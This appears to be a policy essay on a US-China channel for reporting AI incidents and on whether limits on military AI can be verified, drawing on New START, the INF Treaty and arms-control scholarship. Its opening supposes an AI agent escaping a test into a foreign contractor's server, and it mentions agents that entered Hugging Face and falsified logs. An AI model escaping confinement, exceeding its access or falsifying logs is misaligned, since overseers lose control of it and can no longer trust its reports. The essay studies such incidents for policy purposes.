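The threshold for reporting has to depend on something the reporting side can observe. An intrusion into a nuclear network would not work as the threshold, because the company sees only that its agent entered a contractor's server. The American agency may know no more, because China keeps the structure of its warning network secret.

The experts interviewed by VOA suggested different triggers. Triolo gave the example of an agent that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country. That trigger would cover this case as soon as the engineer discovered the escape. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, Washington might never call, since the agent did no damage that Americans could see.

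Triolo's trigger could produce many trivial reports. Suppose American companies record 200 unauthorised entries into Chinese systems a year and only two affect anything important. Leaders who received all 200 would soon stop reading them. The governments could solve this with two levels of reporting. Technical staff would exchange short notices about every confirmed entry, and either side could raise a case to senior officials if it recognised the affected system as sensitive, without having to say why it was.

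#### What to say, and why believe it

The first message could be short, saying when the agent escaped, which internet addresses it used, when the engineer stopped it, and whom to contact. Chinese investigators could check most of this against their own records, much as Soviet ships could check Johnson's message about the aircraft in 1967. The message would not need to describe the model, the purpose of the test or the flaw the agent exploited. China would want to know about the flaw so that it could repair it, but American intelligence agencies might object to revealing a flaw they used themselves.

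American officials should also separate what they know from what the company is still checking. The agents that entered Hugging Face falsified logs, so a company's first account of an escape could be wrong even if everyone there was honest. If Washington said at hour nine that the agent had touched one server, and the Chinese then found it on six, Washington's mistake would look like a lie.

The timing of a message is better evidence that an intrusion was accidental than the accuracy of its details. A deliberate attacker would know the same details, but would have little reason to reveal an intrusion that nobody has complained about. Suppose Chinese officials think an intrusion is equally likely to be accidental or deliberate. If Washington would report 60 per cent of accidents before anyone asked, but only 5 per cent of deliberate attacks, an early report should raise the estimated chance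 of an accident to about 92 per cent. If Washington, once accused, would call 90 per cent of accidents accidental, but also 60 per cent of attacks, the same explanation would raise the chance only to 60 per cent.

The figures are invented, but they illustrate the main reason to report quickly at home. Washington can volunteer the information at hour two, but by hour nine Beijing may already have demanded an explanation, and the same true message would persuade fewer people.

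A history of honest reports would also help. If Washington had sent 30 notices about minor escapes in the past year and Chinese investigators had confirmed them all, Beijing would have some reason to believe the next one. Still, a state might tell the truth about small matters so that it will be believed when it lies about a large one.

### Why a channel might fail

A hotline helps only if the other side answers. Kurt Campbell, then the senior White House official for Asia, said in 2021 that American calls on a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Chinese officers may lack permission to speak before the party leadership has decided on a position. Some Chinese specialists also compare hotlines to seat belts that encourage a driver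 to speed, because the United States may take more risks near China's coast if it can always explain an encounter afterwards.

A written notice avoids part of the problem, because a duty officer can receive it even without permission to reply. But it can go unread if it reaches the wrong person. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries still lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical event for an attack.

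Political disputes can close a channel just when it is most useful. China cancelled several kinds of military talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. Meetings between senior regional commanders resumed only in September 2026 after a two-year freeze, The Korea Times reported. The AI dialogue is also part of the trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. But both presidents have put a lot of effort into those talks and might be slower to abandon them than a meeting of officers. According to VOA, Triolo thinks an incident channel could stay useful when tensions rise, but would last only if both sides protected the sensitive information they exchanged.

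A channel can also lead people to draw the wrong conclusion from silence. In the earlier example, Washington volunteers a report in 60 per cent of accidents and 5 per cent of deliberate attacks. If Chinese officials find an intrusion and have received no report, they should raise the chance of a deliberate attack from 50 to about 70 per cent. But the company may not have noticed that its agent had escaped. A state that sets up a channel without good monitoring at home may therefore make its undetected accidents look more hostile. Both governments could reduce this danger by telling each other how long domestic reports usually take, so that neither takes two hours of silence as a sign of a deliberate attack.

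### Why modest channels may still be worth having

Lonergan emphasises that the new dialogue and channel would not restrain either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and that they have no enforcement or verification. She therefore considers them confidence-building measures rather than arms control. These limits are also why the two governments could accept them. In September Trump was still reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, and a channel for reporting accidents does not reduce that lead.

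Several American specialists have low expectations but want the contacts to continue. Chris McGuire, the former White House official who suggested the nuclear pledge, said the September results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. Sam Bresnick told VOA that the realistic goal for now is a conversation about how each country sees the dangers and what it can do about them within its own system. Such domestic measures would be useful even if the channel failed, since rules requiring companies to detect and report escaped agents would also protect hospitals and power grids at home.

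The strongest argument for a channel is that it costs little compared with the harm it could prevent. It needs a few dozen technical staff on each side, and it could prevent an unnecessary dispersal of nuclear launchers. The two governments do not have to trust each other in general, but each must provide facts that the other can check. A channel is most likely to help with a real accident that the responsible side discovers early, and least likely to help with a secret military operation that has gone wrong.

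Practice would show whether the arrangement works. Operators of the 1963 hotline sent test messages every hour to find any broken circuit before a crisis. Washington and Beijing could rehearse with an incident that is already public. American officials could send a mock notice about the agent that entered the Australian health service, and Chinese officials could reply with the questions they would ask if the service had been theirs. Both sides could then measure how long the notice took to reach someone with authority to act on it.

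## Whether limits on military AI can be verified

Two governments that share an incident channel only have to explain what has already happened. If they agreed to limit what each may build or switch on, they would also need verification, which means checking that the other state is keeping the agreement. Limits on missiles are fairly easy to verify because missiles are large, few and slow to build. Limits on software are much harder to verify, because an update could let a drone that a pilot steers by radio choose its own targets without changing how it looks, and engineers could copy that update to a thousand other drones in an afternoon.

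### What New START's inspectors could count

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side checked the other through national technical means (satellites and other remote intelligence tools), exchanges of data and notifications, and on-site inspections.

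The two governments could use satellite images to count silos and submarines, but not the warheads on each missile. They therefore exchanged detailed lists of their forces twice a year, with an identification number for every missile. Inspectors could then arrive at a base at short notice, choose a missile and compare it with the list. The hosts covered the warheads first, so that inspectors could count them without learning their design.

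Spot checks could miss a violation. If Russia had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks a year would have had about a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. That was probably good enough, because the extra warheads would have gained Russia little against an opponent with submarines at sea.

Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's transparency process a year after it invaded Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. After that, the United States could still count Russian silos from space but had to estimate the number of warheads inside.

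BISI's *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification* argues that by the time the treaty expired, its methods were no longer adequate for new weapons. One example it gives is Avangard, a Russian nuclear glider that manoeuvres on the way to its target. This example is only partly convincing, because Russia showed Avangard to American inspectors in 2019 and the missiles that carry it were counted. Its unusual flight path didn't prevent this, since the weapon still sits in a silo. Autonomous software is harder to verify. A list of drones that have it could be wrong after the next update, and an inspector who opened one of the drones would see the same computer whether or not the software was installed.

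### How much inspection a state can afford

Arms races cost both sides money that an agreement could save, yet agreements are rare. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states refuse inspections that can reveal cheating because these also reveal information that an attacker could use. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears secret cheating, incomplete because a state could end such fears by letting its rival look everywhere.

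In their model, one state may arm secretly while another watches. An agreement must first make cheating unattractive. If future gains count as much as present ones, the condition is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

- λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within one round;
- τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded;
- S is what the agreement saves the two sides, and so the most it can offer as a reward for compliance;
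- G is what the new weapon would gain the cheating state, compared with being punished;
- k is the cost of the effort.

The left side is the reward that a cheating state should expect to lose, because its rival will find out either when monitoring detects the work or when the weapon appears. The right side is the expected net gain from cheating. Suppose λ is 0.2, S is 10 and k is 1. The chance of detection must then be at least 63 per cent if the weapon would gain the state 40, but only about 13 per cent if it would gain 20.

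The agreement must also be safe for the state being inspected. The more inspectors see, the more they learn about its bases, stocks and weak points. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement, and it cannot credibly promise not to. Suppose that level of access gives a 50 per cent chance of detecting cheating. The two states could then limit the weapon worth 20 but not the one worth 40. Coe and Vaynman show that without this danger, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

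Iraq is their most striking case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet he kept obstructing UN inspectors. His palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme, so the inspectors had good reason to search them. But he also had reason to keep them out, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams, and a search would have shown how his guards protected him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden weapons.

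Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal fewer military secrets. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. American officials first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that they could not accept such inspections at home. They later devised a sensor for a Soviet missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles made there. An equivalent for AI would have to detect forbidden software without letting the inspecting country read the code.

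Coe and Vaynman assume in their model that monitoring never produces a false alarm, but they say that a modest rate of false alarms would not change their results much. The rate may be more than modest for software, because an ordinary bug could make a remotely piloted drone behave as if it were autonomous.

### Telling military technology from civilian technology

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, to find out when this trade-off becomes severe. It considers two properties, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and inspectors have to look more closely when it is low. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. The more widely they use it, the more inspectors learn about other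 things while they look.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to limits | Warships, tanks and aircraft: limits with restricted inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel production: limits with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, spacecraft since 1970: a "dead zone" where limits nearly always fail |

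A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors must go inside. States accept this because the inspections reveal little about their tanks or aircraft. Limits on anti-satellite weapons were harder to verify. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to add the American Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. Three rounds of talks failed. Inspections might have settled the matter, but the Reagan administration feared that they would expose other military and civilian secrets.

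A proposed freeze on long-range missiles failed in 1964, but in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit them without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet launch facilities by 1962, but could not tell space rockets from missiles because both used the same boosters and pads. By the early 1970s the two could be told apart because the missiles were in silos, while space rockets still stood on open pads. If Vaynman and Volpe are right, better sensors will do little to help verify limits on military AI unless military and civilian systems also come to look different.

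Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone and predict that attempts to control its military uses will fail. That forecast is an extrapolation, because they left out technologies that only improve other weapons, which is mostly what military AI does. They also judge AI as a single technology, although a limit on one use might have quite different properties. They suggest limiting behaviour instead of capabilities, because a rival can observe the effects of an action without inspecting the technology behind it. However, the rival can then respond only after the damage is done.

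### Four possible limits

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) separate whether countries want a limit from whether they could make one work. Countries weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilising it seems. Lamberth and Scharre consider narrow limits more workable than a ban on all military AI, and the four limits below are all fairly narrow.

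#### No AI in launch orders

A limit could forbid any program to order a nuclear launch, or pass on an order, without a person's action. Satellites could not check whether a state complied. The state could invite foreign officers to watch a drill in which its crews receive an order, confirm it and turn their keys. The visitors would learn that one route to a launch works this way, but they could not rule out a second, more automatic system, such as the Soviet Union's Perimeter.

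To rule out a hidden system, inspectors would have to trace every link between the leader and the missiles. An attacker would need the same information to cut those links, so the loss of security in Coe and Vaynman's model would be enormous. Vaynman and Volpe's measure is less helpful here because it implies that inspections should be tolerable for a niche use like nuclear command, even though that niche holds the secrets that matter most.

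A tamper-evident log would reveal less. A computer would record each human decision and calculate a short code from the new entry and the previous code, so that changing an old entry would change every later code. The state could send its rival the latest code each day without the entries, and disclose a single entry if a dispute arose. Civilian computer systems already use such logs, but no nuclear power is known to have used one to reassure a rival. The log could prove that nobody had altered an entry after it was recorded, but not that the entry was true or that every launch system was connected to the log.

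#### No autonomous attack on nuclear command

Limits on the use of AI in cyberattacks would be verified mostly by the state under attack, which would look for intruders in its own networks. It could seldom tell whether a person or an AI had chosen the target.

A log kept by the attacker would do little to verify compliance. Suppose an American program breaks into a Chinese early-warning network, and China accuses the United States of letting a machine choose the target. The United States could show that it complied by disclosing the entry in which an officer approved the attack, but it would then be admitting to a deliberate attack on nuclear command. If the intrusion was an accident, there would be no approval to disclose, and China could not know whether the United States kept a second log.

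Shared testing procedures look more useful. American and Chinese specialists could design a simulated command network, and each government could use it to test whether its own programs stop at the boundary and ask for permission. The governments would compare methods and results without exchanging the programs. Neither could confirm that the other had deployed the same version it tested, so a government could still evade the rule. The tests would still help a government that wants to avoid accidents.

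A ban on all intrusions into nuclear command, whether a person or an AI chose the target, would be easier to check, because the victim would only have to identify the country responsible. Vaynman and Volpe recommend this kind of limit on behaviour. But both governments would have to give up deliberate attacks as well, which neither has offered to do.

#### A cap on autonomous vessels

Large uncrewed warships are probably the best candidates for a numerical cap. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because spies and newspapers could follow construction that took years in open shipyards. States could use satellites to count uncrewed hulls in much the same way.

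Negotiators could not see which vessels carry autonomous software, so they would have to count every vessel of a design that could use it. SALT II, signed in 1979, had a similar rule for missiles. Once either side had tested a type of missile with several independently aimed warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them.

The rule works badly for small drones. Suppose a cap allows each side 200 autonomous drones, and one side also owns 2,000 remotely piloted drones that a software update could make autonomous. If the cap leaves out the 2,000, that side could multiply its autonomous force by 11 overnight. If the cap includes them, that side must give up most of the drones it uses for ordinary reconnaissance.

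Inspectors could also watch a test in which the owner cuts a vessel's radio link, to see whether it stops or keeps searching for targets. They would learn only what the software did that day, but on later surprise visits they could compare a short code calculated from the installed software with the code from the day of the test. This would show whether the software had changed without revealing the program. The owner could still hide a second computer on board, or keep the autonomous version off the vessel until a war began. A cap on hulls would therefore limit how many large vessels a state could send out at the start of a war, but not how much they could do by themselves.

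#### A limit on large training runs

Training, in which an AI model learns from data, uses many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so a large training run is hard to hide completely. Suppose two states limit training runs to 10²⁶ calculations, and each chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second. A run of that size would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, it would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes.

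*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines a weaker version of this limit, in which the United States and China would have to declare any training run above a threshold in advance and let the other country monitor it. A cap would need similar checks. Companies would keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips, and a joint secretariat would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence and ask for access if they did not match. The chips could also produce a cryptographic statement about their use without disclosing the training method.

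Chip accounting suits both theories better than most checks on software, because a large data centre is a visible industrial site. But the same site may serve commercial products, research and intelligence agencies. Daley warns that monitors could learn how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which facilities do national-security work. Even a series of brief reports could reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, especially if an AI system combined them with satellite images and data on electricity use. Daley proposes what he calls filterability, which means that monitors should be able to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what they collected and kept.

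Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced information leakage in six limited verification tasks. He considers it conjecture that the same methods could protect a whole monitoring system against a hostile state.

A state could evade the limit by building a secret data centre or by splitting a run among companies and countries. More efficient training could also bring a run within the limit legally. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given model to an eighth, about 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts would be enough. Some models also improve by reasoning for longer when people use them, without a new training run. Finally, monitors cannot undo a forbidden run if they discover it after engineers have copied the finished model.

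The scope of a limit on computing matters as much to strategic stability as its enforcement. The limit would cover large general-purpose models, but a program that recognises missile launchers in satellite images may need only a tiny fraction of the permitted computing, which would leave China unprotected from the software it has most reason to fear.

#### The four limits compared

The last column contains rough judgements about a state that cheats without being caught.

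| Limit | Best check | Easiest evasion | How far anyone has tried the check | Gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in launch orders | Demonstrations and sealed logs | A hidden second system | No known use between rivals | Very small if the state trusts its second strike |
| No autonomous attack on nuclear command | The victim's own network records | Denying responsibility | States investigate intrusions, but seldom learn whether a person chose the target | Moderate, mainly speed |
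| Cap on autonomous vessels | Counting hulls | Updating vessels outside the cap | Navies have long counted ships, but not autonomous ones | Moderate for large ships, greater for small drones |
| Limit on large training runs | Chip records and electricity use | Hidden, split or more efficient runs | Small technical tests | Possibly very large |

The first limit, keeping nuclear launch decisions under human control, is the hardest to inspect but may need inspection least. AI Frontiers argues that no government is likely to hand those decisions to machines, now or later. Under Coe and Vaynman's condition, a state that would gain almost nothing from a weapon would comply with a limit on it even with no chance of being caught. Training runs leave more physical evidence, but a government that expects advanced AI to bring lasting dominance would have more to gain from breaking a limit on them.

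### Why sceptics reject such agreements

Some critics think better sensors would not solve the main problem. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, argues that China and Russia do not want stability as the United States defines it, because they want to overturn the order that such stability would preserve. He concludes that these opposing aims make meaningful arms control impossible. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, emphasise how much AI could add to a state's power, which is why the United States, China and others are investing heavily in it.

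Coe and Vaynman's model partly answers Trachtenberg. If monitoring catches cheating quickly enough, it does not matter whether the other side is content with the existing order, because even an ambitious state can prefer saving money to a race it would not win. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles in 1972 even though they disagreed about how the world should be ordered. This answer fails if one side expects to win the race outright. Daley concedes that a leader who thinks a head start in AI will be decisive has no reason to help a rival with monitoring.

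Even a workable verification system depends on governments being willing to use it. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before the details of enforcement matter, and that they probably are not open to one today. CNAS (2022) adds that states most need arms control during intense rivalry or war, when they find it hardest to trust each other.

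Opponents at home can also keep raising the standard of proof. In early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no scientist had calculated that seven inspections were enough and three too few. Daley regards both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that required inspections.

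He expects the same argument over AI. Opponents of a training limit could treat every imaginable evasion as proof that the limit is worthless, and demands for more access would then revive fears of spying. One of his remedies is to have independent experts test evasion methods beforehand, so that negotiators know which ones work and how often inspectors would miss them.

### Agreements that held without full checks

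Governments often accept agreements that they cannot fully verify. Uppsala University (2026) found that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. It considers leaving out oversight a deliberate political choice, but one that makes agreements fragile, because nothing in them slows their collapse once trust declines.

Arms agreements without inspections have a mixed record. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit, and American officials accepted the lack of inspections because they thought their own intelligence would detect any violation. In 1991 George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. Both countries withdrew many, though American officials later doubted that Russia had finished. But the Soviet Union also signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built an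 enormous germ-weapons programme, which it could disguise as medical research.

These cases support relying on partial checks where a violation would be visible or would gain little, but they also show that states can hide banned programmes in ordinary-looking laboratories. By that standard, an unverified promise to keep AI out of launch orders is a reasonable risk. An unverified cap on small autonomous drones would be more like the ban on germ weapons, because violations could be hidden.

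*How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (Maas, 2019) draws three lessons from nuclear history. The first is that norms backed by institutions can slow the spread of a weapon. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. That restraint was only partly verified. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid much of its nuclear programme even though it had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections.

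Maas's second lesson is that organised groups of experts can help bring about arms control. Daley gives the example of scientists who spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, long before governments agreed on the 1996 treaty that used their work. He thinks AI changes too quickly for a project of that length and suggests short rounds of joint testing, which could begin unofficially. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs notes that some experts think nuclear analogies distract from the new problems of AI. That objection applies more strongly to copying warhead limits than to copying the way scientists from rival states tested their instruments together.

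The third lesson is that verification can work as intended and still miss dangerous faults. Maas argues that many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", failures caused by unforeseen interactions between the parts of a complicated system. He therefore considers assurances of meaningful human control largely inadequate. For example, a sealed log might prove that an officer approved every attack. But if two programs had misread the same radar signal and each had treated the other's error as confirmation, the log would show a lawful human decision based on a false alarm. Joint tests in which engineers deliberately feed such errors into a system would be more likely to expose the fault.
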